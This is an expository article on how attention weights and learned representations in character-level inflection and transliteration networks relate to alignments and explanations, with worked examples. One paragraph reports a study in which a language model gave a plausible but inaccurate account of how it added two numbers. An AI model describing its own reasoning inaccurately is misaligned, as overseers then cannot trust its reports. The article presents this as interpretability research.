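# What attention weights and learned representations reveal in character-level neural models, and how far they explain behaviour

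## The tasks, the networks and what counts as an explanation

Character-level transduction is the mapping of one string of characters to another, such as a word's spelling to its pronunciation. Linguists and programmers once wrote the rules for such mappings by hand. A neural network instead learns the mapping from example pairs and stores it in a million or more numerical parameters, which people can't interpret just by reading them. Researchers who want to know how the network gets from one string to the other usually start with either its attention weights or the vectors (lists of numbers) that it computes for each input character. The attention weights show how much weight the network gives each position in the input as it produces each output character.

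In *Morphological Inflection Generation with Hard Monotonic Attention*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2016) examined both attention weights and learned representations on a small scale. The paper appeared at a conference in 2017, and later work usually cites it with that date. It compares two networks that read the input differently, and it is a good starting case because the words are short and the networks small.

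### Three tasks on short strings

Morphological inflection means producing a required form of a word from its dictionary form, the lemma, and a set of grammatical tags. For example, German *hart* ("hard") with tags for a masculine superlative adjective can become *härtestem*. Some data sets start from an inflected form instead. In one of Aharoni and Goldberg's examples, networks trained on only 500 pairs of this type had to turn *flog* ("flew") into *fliege*, a present subjunctive of the same verb. This requires keeping *f*, *l* and *g*, replacing *o* with *ie*, and adding a final *e*.

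Converting spelling to sound is much the same kind of task for the network. The input *action* should give AE K SH AH N, where each code stands for one sound and the letters *t* and *i* together correspond to SH. Transliteration rewrites a name in another script. For example, AACHEN becomes 아헨 in Korean, and the Russian letter Х becomes the two Latin letters *Kh* in *Khrushchev*. These examples come from *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, in which Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018) trained the same set of networks on all three tasks.

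In each case a person can usually write down the correct alignment, that is, the pairing of output characters with the input characters they come from. The data sets contain only the strings, and Wu and colleagues point out that labels for individual letters rarely come with them. But a German speaker can easily pair the letters of *flog* with those of *fliege*, and alignment programs can do a fair job from the strings alone. Most of these alignments are monotonic, meaning their links never cross, so the input can be read from left to right. In Hebrew, the tie between letter and sound is so local that *ReNikud* (2026), a Hebrew pronunciation system, predicts a consonant, vowel and stress for each letter. An exception comes from Pingelapese, a language of Micronesia, where the infinitive *mejr* has the gerund *mejmejr*, and a network that copies the first part twice has to jump back in the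 input.

The small scale of these tasks also makes the networks easier to study. The complete record of a network's attention as it turns *flog* into *fliege* is a grid of six rows and four columns, not counting any markers for the start and end of the word. Wu, Cotterell and Hulden (2020) observe in *Applying the Transformer to Character-level Transduction* that inflection requires little long-distance memory and no choice between word meanings. Training sets typically contain around 10,000 examples per language, and many entrants in the field's shared competitions have trained their networks on laptop processors. A researcher can therefore train a network many times and read every letter it got wrong.

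Linguists have also named much of what a network might learn here. The change from *o* to *ie* in *fliege* is ablaut, a change of stem vowel that marks a grammatical difference. The *ä* in *härtestem* is umlaut. Finnish, Turkish and Hungarian have vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a suffix must match those of the stem. Sounds have phonological features such as voicing and lip rounding. Researchers therefore have a list of things to look for in these networks, which they don't have for a network that sorts film reviews.

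### Encoder, decoder and soft attention

The standard network of the mid-2010s has two parts: an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Take *flog* again. The encoder first replaces each letter with an embedding, a vector that it learns in training and that is the same for every *o* in every word. A recurrent network then moves through the word from left to right, keeping a running vector that it updates at each letter. In its simplest form the update is

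$$\overrightarrow{h}_j = \tanh\left(U\,e(x_j) + V\,\overrightarrow{h}_{j-1} + b\right)$$

where $e(x_j)$ is the embedding of the letter at position $j$, $\overrightarrow{h}_{j-1}$ is the running vector from the letter before, $U$, $V$ and $b$ are learned parameters, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Real systems use a more elaborate update, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has learned gates that control how much of the old vector survives.

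A second recurrent network, with its own parameters, reads the word from right to left. The encoder state for a letter, $h_j$, is formed by concatenating the two networks' running vectors at that letter. In Aharoni and Goldberg's analysis, each vector had 100 numbers, so each state had 200.

By the time the left-to-right network reaches the *o* of *flog*, it has read *f* and *l*, and the right-to-left network has read *g*. The state at position three therefore contains some information about all four letters. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) intended this when they introduced soft attention for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. They wanted each state to summarise the whole sentence, with most detail about the nearby words. This spread of information between positions is called context mixing. It makes the network much harder to interpret,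 because the state at the *o* doesn't represent only the letter *o*.

The decoder is a further recurrent network and writes one character at a time. At output step $i$ it has a state of its own, $s_i$, which summarises what it has written so far. Soft attention lets it consult the encoder states, and begins by giving each input position a score, $e_{ij}$, for how well its state fits the decoder's present state. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried three ways of scoring:

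$$e_{ij} = s_i^\top h_j \qquad e_{ij} = s_i^\top W h_j \qquad e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh\left(W[s_i; h_j]\right)$$

The first is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The second puts a learned matrix $W$ between them, so that the encoder and decoder need not lay out their information in the same way. The third joins the vectors and passes them through a small neural network, much as Bahdanau and colleagues had done. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1:

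$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

Last comes the context vector, a weighted average of the encoder states:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j$$

Suppose the decoder has written *fl* and is about to write *i*. Let the states have two numbers each instead of 200, let the decoder state be (1, 1), and use the dot product. The calculation below uses invented values for the encoder states.

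| Letter | Encoder state | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| l | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| o | (2, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
| g | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

The exponentials add up to about 26.5, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The context vector is roughly (1.7, 0.8), which is close to the state at the *o*, with a little of the other three mixed in.

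To choose a character, the network of Luong and colleagues joins the context vector to the decoder state and computes a probability for every character in the output alphabet:

$$p(y_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_s \tanh\left(W_c[c_i; s_i]\right)\right)$$

The decoder state is a separate input here, so information can reach the output without passing through the current attention weights. A decoder that has just written *flie* might well favour *g* because of the German verbs in its training data, whatever those weights are.

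Every step in this chain is differentiable, so training can adjust the scoring along with the rest of the network, without being given an alignment. Aharoni and Goldberg compared soft attention with hard attention, in which each output step reads a single encoder state instead of an average. For soft attention, they built their own version of Luong and colleagues' network.

People read attention weights as a kind of explanation from the beginning. Bahdanau and colleagues drew them as a shaded grid and took the shading to show which source words mattered more in producing each translated word. In one of their examples, the network translates "the man" as *l'homme*, and while writing *l'* it gives weight to "man" as well as to "the", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the word that follows. However, the formulas do not guarantee that such a reading is right.

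### The transformer

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues dropped recurrence and built the whole network out of attention. Their transformer still has an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder still attends to the encoder's output. Within the encoder, every input position also attends to every other input position, and within the decoder, every output position attends to itself and the ones before it. Attention uses three learned projections of the vectors, called queries, keys and values. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a score, and the scores determine the weights used to average the values. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer had six layers in both the encoder and the decoder, with eight heads per layer. The character-level version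 that Wu and colleagues described in 2020 has four layers in each, with four heads per layer. It reached 95.6 per cent accuracy on inflection averaged over 52 languages, against 94.8 for the best single recurrent network. *Mind Your Moras* (2026), a study of errors in Japanese inflection, still uses networks of this type.

Switching from a recurrent network to a transformer gives researchers more attention weights to inspect. A recurrent network with soft attention produces one grid of weights per word. A transformer with four layers each in the encoder and decoder, and four heads per layer, produces 48 (sixteen in the encoder, sixteen in the decoder and sixteen between them), so a researcher looking for a grid that resembles a linguist's alignment has many more to choose from. The switch also changes what it means to find information about a letter's position in the network. A recurrent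 network gets the order of the letters by reading them in sequence, and whether its states record that a letter was third in its word is an open question. A transformer does not read the letters in sequence, so its designers add a vector for each position to the embeddings, and position information is therefore expected in its lowest layer.

### Where the model looks, what its vectors contain, what it uses

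Attention weights and encoder states are relevant to three questions that are easy to confuse: which parts of the input the model attends to, what information its vectors contain, and what information it uses to produce the output.

If the network puts 0.76 of its weight on the third position of *flog* while writing *i*, the state at the *o* has the largest share in the average. This doesn't show which letter supplied the information, because that state also contains information about the *g*. Probes have a similar limit. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's internal vectors. If it can tell from an encoder state whether the state's letter stood first, second or third, then the state contains the position, but the decoder may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues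 (2026) write that a successful probe establishes that information is present, but a claim that the model uses it needs a causal test, such as removing the information and watching the output. They also think attention maps alone cannot establish that the model uses the information.

A network may not use the information that a probe can easily read from its vectors. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet swapping those vectors for others did not change the answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. The result shows that neither probing nor swapping can replace the other as a test. However, counting objects is very different from inflecting verbs,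 and the result does not show how often the two tests disagree in a character-level network.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model used to reach its output. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help users, because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, but they would still give a false account of how the system decided.

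*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. According to the company's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible, but it does not match what the researchers found inside the model. Anthropic concedes that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, but tracing still gives more direct evidence of how the model adds than the model's own description does.

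In the tasks above, an attention map that aligns *o* with *ie* is plausible because it agrees with what a linguist would draw. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements and human-made reference answers measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because they reflect what people think the model ought to do. Agreement with the known alignments therefore cannot show that a map is faithful. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that a faithful explanation may also look strange to people. Because of context mixing, for example, a network could pick up the *g* of *flog* from the state at the *o*, where the right-to-left reading had left a trace of it. A map that put its weight on the *o* instead of the *g* would then be the accurate one.

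*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness use proxies, which rest on different assumptions. One common test erases the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will pass such tests for every model and input, and they argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary by task. On that view, attention could fail to explain how a network classifies film reviews and still be a good enough explanation for inflection, but it would have to be tested on inflection.

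Aharoni and Goldberg wrote before most of this debate, and they mainly wanted to build a hard-attention network that inflects words well after training on few examples. They then asked whether the alignments of the hard and soft networks followed the left-to-right order of the data, and which network's alignments suited the task better. They also asked what the encoder states contain. The soft-attention network has no built-in rule to move through the word in order, and they wondered whether it does so because its encoder learns to record each letter's position. That explanation requires the decoder to use the recorded position, and they did not test whether it does.

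## How hard attention models are built

Hard attention is more difficult to train than soft attention. Ordinary training adjusts each parameter in the direction that improves the output. This works for soft attention because a small change in the scores slightly changes the weighted average. In hard attention, such a change usually leaves the same position with the highest score, so the output stays the same and provides no direction for the adjustment. Aharoni and Goldberg avoided this problem by giving the network the right positions in advance. In 2018, Wu and colleagues treated the position as unknown and summed the probabilities over all possible positions.

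### A pointer that moves forward

Aharoni and Goldberg's decoder has a pointer to one encoder state. Because inflection is nearly monotonic, the pointer only needs to move right, one place at a time, so they added a symbol for that movement, "step", to the output alphabet. At each turn the decoder picks one symbol from this alphabet, either a character to write or "step".

The model has no attention weights. Its decoder is an LSTM that takes as input the encoder state under the pointer, vectors for the required grammatical tags, and an embedding of its last action. It computes a probability for every action and takes the most likely one. If that action is a character, the decoder writes it and the pointer stays where it is. If it is a step, the pointer moves to the next encoder state and the decoder writes nothing.

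To train it, they needed a correct sequence of actions for each pair of words. They first ran a separate alignment program, by Sudoh, Mori and Nagata, which prefers pairings of letters that it has often seen elsewhere in the data. It links one input letter to one output letter, or leaves an input letter without a partner (a deletion), or leaves an output letter without one (an insertion). A short procedure, Algorithm 1 in their paper, then goes through the links from left to right:

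- For a deletion, add a step.
- For anything else, add the output letter, and then a step unless the next link is an insertion.

Take *legte* ("laid"), which has to become the subjunctive *lege*. The *t* disappears and every other letter survives.

| Link | Actions added |
|---|---|
| l → l | l, step |
| e → e | e, step |
| g → g | g, step |
| t → nothing | step |
| e → e | e, step |

The whole sequence is l, step, e, step, g, step, step, e, step. The two consecutive steps move the pointer past the *t*.

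Turning *flog* into *fliege* requires insertions. Suppose the program links *o* to *i* and treats both *e*s as insertions. After writing *i*, the procedure keeps the pointer on the *o* because an insertion comes next, adds *e*, and only then steps. It does the same at the *g*. The resulting sequence is f, step, l, step, i, e, step, g, e, step, so the decoder writes *ie* while reading the *o* and *ge* while reading the *g*.

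Training is then a series of classification problems with known answers, in which the network predicts the next action from the word, the tags and the actions so far. The network has sensible alignments from the first training example, while a soft-attention network must learn them as it learns to inflect.

The pointer's path depends on decisions made before training, such as the choice of aligner. *Align and Copy* (Makarov, Ruzsics and Clematide, 2017) extended the model for that year's shared task, a competition in which teams train on the same data. It added a mechanism for copying the letter under the pointer, and also tried a deliberately crude aligner. This aligner pairs the first letter with the first, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter word runs out, so that the *t* of *legte* goes with the last *e* of *lege*. The paper compared the two aligners by their accuracy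 on development data, averaged over 52 languages. With 100 training examples per language, the crude aligner did slightly better, at 43.8 per cent against 41.3. With 1,000 it did clearly worse, at 75.8 against 81.4, and with 10,000 only slightly worse, at 93.3 against 94.6. A network can therefore learn to inflect well with its pointer on the wrong letter, presumably because each encoder state also carries information about the letters around it.

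The choice of actions also affects where the pointer is when the decoder writes a letter. Makarov and colleagues built another version with an edit list, whose actions are copy, delete and write. Turning *fliegen* into *flog* takes 14 actions with the original list, counting the markers for the beginning and end of the word, and nine with the edit list. With the original list, the decoder writes the *o* while its pointer is on the *i* of *fliegen*. With the edit list, it first deletes *i* and *e*, so its pointer is on the *g* when it writes the *o*. Anyone who treated the pointer's position as an explanation would therefore explain the same vowel change in two different ways, only because the lists follow different conventions about whether to delete before writing.

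### Which languages favoured the pointer

Aharoni and Goldberg compared the pointer with soft attention on three data sets, using the majority vote of five networks of each kind. On CELEX, a set of German verb forms with 500 training words for each of four tasks, soft attention got 87.0 per cent of the words right and the pointer 89.44. The best earlier system, a weighted finite-state transducer (a rule-like machine with learned weights) tailored to such tasks, scored 88.3. Both neural networks fitted the training words about equally well, so the pointer did better because it generalised better. Aharoni and Goldberg attributed this to its built-in order, which leaves less to learn from a small sample.

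The 2016 shared task, a competition run by the computational linguistics group SIGMORPHON, provided about 12,800 training examples for each of ten languages. On this data, soft attention scored higher than hard attention, with 96.34 per cent against 95.61.

| Language | Main type of inflection | Soft | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | suffixes and stem changes | 92.18 | 92.21 |
| German | suffixes and stem changes | 96.51 | 96.58 |
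| Spanish | suffixes and stem changes | 98.88 | 98.92 |
| Georgian | material on both sides of the stem | 98.88 | 98.12 |
| Finnish | chains of suffixes, vowel harmony | 96.99 | 95.91 |
| Turkish | chains of suffixes, vowel harmony | 99.37 | 97.99 |
| Hungarian | chains of suffixes, vowel harmony | 97.01 | 96.25 |
| Navajo | consonant harmony | 95.41 | 93.01 |
| Arabic | vowels set into a consonant frame | 99.30 | 98.77 |
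| Maltese | vowels set into a consonant frame | 88.86 | 88.32 |

They attributed the split to the kind of change each language makes to its words. Russian, German and Spanish mostly add suffixes and alter letters in the stem, which a pointer moving to the right handles easily. In most of the others, the correct letter may depend on one much further back. For example, the last vowel of a Turkish suffix has to match a vowel in the stem, and a soft-attention decoder can attend to the stem when it writes the suffix.

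This is a reasonable account, but the results give it only modest support. The pointer's three wins are tiny, at 0.03 to 0.07 of a percentage point. Its losses are large enough to matter, but on the same paper's much larger Wiktionary data set, the pointer beat soft attention in Finnish, one of the harmony languages, by 95.75 to 93.16 on nouns and adjectives and narrowly on verbs. Over the whole Wiktionary set, which has up to 360,000 training examples per language, it led by 96.55 to 95.7. So the pointer can help even when there is plenty of data, and it doesn't always do worse on languages with vowel harmony. The decoder can get information about a distant vowel without pointing to it, because it keeps a record of what it has already written and the encoder state under the pointer contains information from the whole word.

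### Adding up every alignment

One weakness of the pointer model is that it learns only the aligner's action sequence for each word, even when other sequences write the same word. For example, l, step, e, step, g, e, step, step, step also writes *lege*. Aharoni and Goldberg acknowledge in a footnote that their model searches for the best action sequence, which may not give the best word, and that summing over all the sequences for each word would be computationally hard.

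Wu and colleagues found a version of hard attention in which the adding up is easy. They dropped the steps and let every output character align with any one input position, in any order. Let $a_i$ be the position that goes with output character $y_i$, and let $y_{<i}$ be the characters before it. The alignment is a hidden variable: the data do not include it, so the probability of the output word $y$ given the input $x$ is a sum over all the alignments that might have produced it:

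$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a_1, \ldots, a_m} \; \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(a_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\; p(y_i \mid a_i, y_{<i}, x)$$

With $n$ input letters and $m$ output letters, there are $n^m$ alignments. For *flog* and *fliege*, that is $4^6$, or 4,096. The number quickly becomes unmanageable for longer words.

The way out is the distributive law of school algebra. Write $t_i(j)$ for the product of two probabilities: that output character $i$ aligns with position $j$, and that position $j$ then yields the right character. For two output characters and two positions the sum has four terms, and it factorises:

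$$t_1(1)t_2(1) + t_1(1)t_2(2) + t_1(2)t_2(1) + t_1(2)t_2(2) = \big(t_1(1)+t_1(2)\big)\big(t_2(1)+t_2(2)\big)$$

The same rearrangement works for any length, and it turns the long sum into a product of short ones:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\; p(y_i \mid a_i = j, y_{<i}, x)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability that output character $i$ aligns with position $j$, and the network computes it with the same softmax that a soft model uses for its attention weights. For *flog* and *fliege*, the calculation now takes six sums of four terms each. The result is exact and differentiable, so ordinary training works without an aligner.

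The factorisation assumes that, given the input and the characters written so far, the position for the next character is independent of the positions chosen earlier. If $t_2(1)$ had one value after position 1 and another after position 2, it would have to stay inside the bracket. Wu and colleagues satisfy this assumption by making the decoder state summarise only the characters already written. They therefore had to give up input feeding, a popular addition in which the decoder also receives the result of its previous attention step.

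The assumption is plausible even though attention usually moves from left to right in this task. A decoder that has written *fl* can infer from those letters that it should be near the third position, without a record of where it has attended. Removing input feeding did not lower accuracy either. Large soft-attention networks with equal numbers of parameters reached 91.1 per cent accuracy on inflection with input feeding and 92.2 per cent without it.

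Brown and colleagues used the same rearrangement in 1993 in the first of IBM's statistical translation models. Later neural work with hard attention instead estimated the sum by sampling a few positions at each step, which makes training noisy. Wu and colleagues' large model reached 92.8 per cent on inflection when trained by sampling, and 93.6 per cent when trained with the exact sum.

### Before or after the softmax

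Wu and colleagues' soft and hard models have identical parameters: the same encoder, the same scoring matrix and the same output layer. They differ in where the weights enter. With the decoder state $s_i$, the encoder states $h_j$ and the output matrices $W_c$ and $W_s$ as before, the soft model averages the states and then predicts:

$$p(y_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_s \tanh\big(W_c[\textstyle\sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j;\, s_i]\big)\Big)$$

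The hard model makes a separate prediction from each state and then averages the predictions:

$$p(y_i) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\; \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_s \tanh\big(W_c[h_j;\, s_i]\big)\Big)$$

The two formulas agree when one weight is 1 and the others are 0, but they can differ a lot when the weight is spread out. As an invented example, suppose the *o* and the *g* of *flog* each have a weight of 0.5. The state at the *o* gives the characters *i*, *g* and *e* final scores of 4, −4 and 3, and the state at the *g* gives them −4, 4 and 3. The example leaves out the tanh so that averaging the states also averages the scores.

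| Character | From the *o* alone | From the *g* alone | Soft model | Hard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| g | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| e | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.27 |

The soft model gives *e* a probability of 91 per cent, although each state alone would rank it second. In the blend, the scores for *i* and *g* cancel out and the moderate score for *e* remains. The hard model can't give *e* such a high probability, because it never gives a character a higher probability than the highest that any single state would give. Its output is a sum with one term for each position, so a reader can see how much each position contributes.

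The name "hard" is slightly misleading here, since the model computes a prediction for every input position instead of picking one. It therefore runs the output softmax once for every input letter. This takes little compute with an alphabet of a few dozen characters, but Wu and colleagues considered it impractical for translation, which has tens of thousands of possible output words.

Wu and colleagues tested the models on inflection in 51 languages, with about 10,000 training examples for most of them. Among the large models, soft attention reached 92.2 per cent accuracy, Aharoni and Goldberg's pointer 92.8 and the exact sum 93.6. On converting spelling to sound, the exact sum got 28.2 per cent of words wrong, soft attention 28.6 and the pointer 29.9. Part of the pointer's errors come from words like *action*, where two letters stand for one sound. Wu and colleagues note that the pointer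 can directly use only the last letter of the group to predict such a sound.

### Forbidding the pointer to go back

These results were surprising because the tasks are nearly all monotonic, yet a model free to jump around the input had beaten one that could only move forward. Wu and Cotterell (2019), in *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, suspected that the forward-only model did worse because it relied on a separate aligner, whose mistakes the network could not correct. They built a model that also moves only forward but learns the alignment and the inflection together.

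A rule against moving back requires knowing the last position, so the independence assumption has to go. In its place, each position may depend on the one immediately before. If the previous character aligned with position $k$, every position before $k$ gets a probability of exactly zero and the rest share the total:

$$p(a_i = j \mid a_{i-1} = k) = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{l \ge k} \exp(e_{il})} \quad \text{for } j \ge k$$

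In the earlier example, scores of 0, 1, 3 and 1 for the letters of *flog* gave weights of 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10. If the previous output character aligned with the *l*, the *f* is now excluded and the other three letters get weights of about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11.

The sum over alignments no longer splits into separate factors, but a standard method, the forward algorithm, still computes it exactly. Let $F_i(j)$ be the total probability of having written the first $i$ characters with the last of them aligned to position $j$. Each value follows from the ones before:

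$$F_i(j) = p(y_i \mid a_i = j) \sum_{k \le j} p(a_i = j \mid a_{i-1} = k)\; F_{i-1}(k)$$

The probability of the word is the sum of $F_m(j)$ over all positions. Of the 4,096 alignments between *flog* and *fliege*, only 84 never move backwards, and the algorithm covers them all without listing them. It adds another factor of the input length to the computing time.

Wu and Cotterell compared three networks with the same number of parameters. On inflection, soft attention scored 92.9 per cent, unrestricted hard attention 93.8 and monotonic hard attention 94.4. These scores are comparable with each other but not directly with those from the 2018 paper, whose networks took in the grammatical tags differently. A further variant, with extra parameters for the size of each jump, also scored 94.4 on inflection but did better at converting spelling to sound. The order restriction therefore helped,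 as long as the network could learn its own alignments. This also weakens the idea that languages with long-range dependencies need attention that can move backwards. The restriction applies only to positions and does not limit the information in the encoder states. *The SIGMORPHON 2019 Shared Task* (McCarthy, Vylomova and colleagues, 2019) used soft attention and three kinds of hard attention, two of them monotonic, as the official baselines for inflection.

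### Sparse attention

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a soft-attention model always mixes in a little of every letter. Sparse attention replaces the softmax with a function that can give zeros. Sparsemax, for example, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and turns anything negative into zero, with the threshold set so that the weights add up to 1. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, put it in a wider family called entmax, with a setting $r$ greater than 1:

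$$\alpha_{ij} = \max\big((r-1)\,e_{ij} - \tau,\; 0\big)^{1/(r-1)}$$

At $r = 2$ this is sparsemax, and as $r$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. Scores of 0, 1, 1.6 and 1 for the letters of *flog* give these weights:

| Letter | Softmax | Entmax, r = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| l | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| o | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| g | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

With the more spread-out scores of the earlier example (0, 1, 3 and 1), both sparse functions put all the weight on the *o*, so the decoder reads a single state, as in hard attention. When the weight is spread over a few states, the decoder still averages them before the output layer's softmax. Sparse attention therefore lies between soft and hard attention, and it trains in the ordinary way.

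Peters and colleagues tried it on the 2018 shared task, training one network on all 86 languages with about 10,000 examples each. They report that sparse attention made the model easier to interpret without lowering accuracy, but accuracy held up only when the output layer was sparse too. With an ordinary softmax output, accuracy was 93.15 per cent for soft attention, 92.32 for entmax at 1.5 and 90.98 for sparsemax. With a sparsemax output, the three were close, at 94.59, 94.47 and 94.32. Most of the gain came from making the output sparse, which lets the network rule out nearly all wrong words. For the past participle of *draw*, their best model gave a probability above zero to only three strings, including *drawn* and *drawed*.

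### What the transformer changed

In 2020, Wu and colleagues' character-level transformer overtook the leading model on inflection, Wu and Cotterell's recurrent network with monotonic hard attention. The transformer had fewer parameters, 7.4 million against 8.7 million, and no built-in preference for reading from left to right. Its advantage shrank on longer words.

Researchers had previously got poor results from transformers on such tasks. Wu and colleagues traced this mainly to batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each parameter update. Recurrent models typically used a batch size of about 20, while the transformer outperformed them only at 128 or more. Wiemerslage, Gorman and Wense (2024), in *Quantifying the Hyperparameter Sensitivity of Neural Networks for Character-level Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, did not find the transformer especially sensitive to batch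 size, so that part of the explanation is in doubt.

*On Biasing Transformer Attention Towards Monotonicity* (Rios, Amrhein and colleagues, 2021) combines the transformer with monotonic attention by adding a penalty during training. The penalty applies whenever the average position attended to moves back from one output step to the next. Weights of 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10 on positions 1 to 4, for example, give an average of 2.92. In converting English spelling to sound, the penalty raised the share of steps without a backward move from 77.0 to 84.6 per cent, but the share of wrong words went from 27.8 to 28.0 per cent, well within the variation between training runs. Restricting only some of the heads brought small gains on some tasks. Rios and colleagues suggest that forcing every head to move forward may limit what the heads can represent together. They also point out that after several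 layers of self-attention, it is unclear how far an encoder state still represents one input letter, so keeping the positions in order may have little point.

Work on inflection has since moved to other parts of the design, such as how the network takes in grammatical tags. Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, call character-level transformers the dominant approach to inflection. They compared five of them, all with ordinary attention, on Spanish verbs. When only a tenth of the training verbs belonged to a certain irregular class, the standard design got 59 per cent of forms right, while designs that gave all the tags the same fixed position got 68 to 70 per cent.

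Hard attention now serves mostly as a reference point. *Improving Low-Resource Morphological Inflection via Self-Supervised Objectives* (2025) cites Wu and Cotterell's model alongside the transformer, and *Mind Your Moras* mentions monotonic attention as an earlier way to help with rare forms. *Character-Level Transformer for Tajik-Persian Transliteration with a Parallel Lexical Corpus* (2026) uses a transformer as its main model and a recurrent network with attention as a baseline.

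## Comparing attention maps with letter-by-letter alignments

Researchers usually draw a network's attention weights for a word as a heatmap, with a row for each output character, a column for each input position and darker shading for larger weights. A dark diagonal from top left to bottom right means attention moved through the word in order. In an alignment, two letters are either linked or not, so comparing one with a heatmap requires a rule for turning weights into links.

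### From weights to links

The usual rule links each output character to the input position with the largest weight. A transformer has several heads per layer, so people often average them first. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, write the rule like this, for a layer with $H$ heads:

$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = \arg\max_{k} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{h}_{ik} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

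If $A_{ij} = 1$, output character $i$ is linked to input character $j$. The rule gives every output character exactly one link, even if the attention weight is spread almost evenly or the character has no real counterpart in the input.

Another rule keeps every weight above a threshold, so a character can have several links or none. In the earlier example, the letters of *flog* had weights of 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10 as the decoder wrote the *i* of *fliege*. The largest-weight rule links *i* only to *o*. A threshold of 0.1 also links it to *l* and *g*, whose weights are 0.102 before rounding, while a threshold of 0.11 again links it only to *o*. With sparse attention, a researcher can count every nonzero weight as a link instead of choosing a threshold.

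### Two German verbs

Aharoni and Goldberg compared the alignments of their two networks on German verbs from the development part of CELEX, which neither network had trained on. They printed maps for two pairs, *flog* to *fliege* and *legte* to *lege*. The soft-attention maps were monotonic too, although nothing in that network forces attention to move forward. The network had learned the order from the word pairs alone, which supports the assumption behind the pointer.

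For *fliege*, the networks differed on one letter, the *e* before the *g*. The pointer network linked both the *i* and this *e* to the *o*, as a linguist would. Soft attention also linked the *i* to the *o*, but it linked the *e* to the *g*, along with the *g* itself. On their conference poster, Aharoni and Goldberg called the hard alignments "more linguistically-sensible".

That is a fair description of this map, but the map covers only one word, and they did not score either network's alignments over the whole data set. It's also unclear whether soft attention made a mistake that affects the network's output. Because of context mixing, the state at the *g* may contain all the information the decoder needs to write *e*.

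The comparison is also uneven, because the pointer network learned its steps from the output of a separate alignment program and soft attention did not. The pointer network's sensible alignments therefore partly show that it learned to reproduce that program's output well. If Aharoni and Goldberg had trained it on the crude aligner that Makarov and colleagues tried later, it would presumably have reproduced that aligner's wrong links.

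### Counting crossed links

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 with a hard-attention network that learns its alignments without an aligner. They also counted non-monotonic alignments over whole data sets for converting English spelling to sound, using the pronouncing dictionaries CMUDict and NETtalk. They drew a link wherever an attention weight, or an alignment probability in the hard-attention network, was larger than 0.1, and called an alignment non-monotonic if any two of its links crossed.

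| Dictionary | Words | Attention | Words with crossed links | Of these, wrong | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMUDict | 113,438 | soft | 320 | 51% | 15% |
| CMUDict | 113,438 | hard | 103 | 64% | 15% |
| NETtalk | 20,008 | soft | 36 | 14% | 6% |
| NETtalk | 20,008 | hard | 13 | 8% | 6% |

Crossings are very rare, occurring in fewer than three words per thousand even with soft attention on CMUDict. This partly addresses the problem, because the network could attend to letters in any order and had no aligner to imitate, yet it still went through almost every word in order. On CMUDict, words with crossed links are also more likely to be mispronounced, so a crossing is a useful warning sign there. NETtalk had six errors among 49 crossings, which is too few to conclude much.

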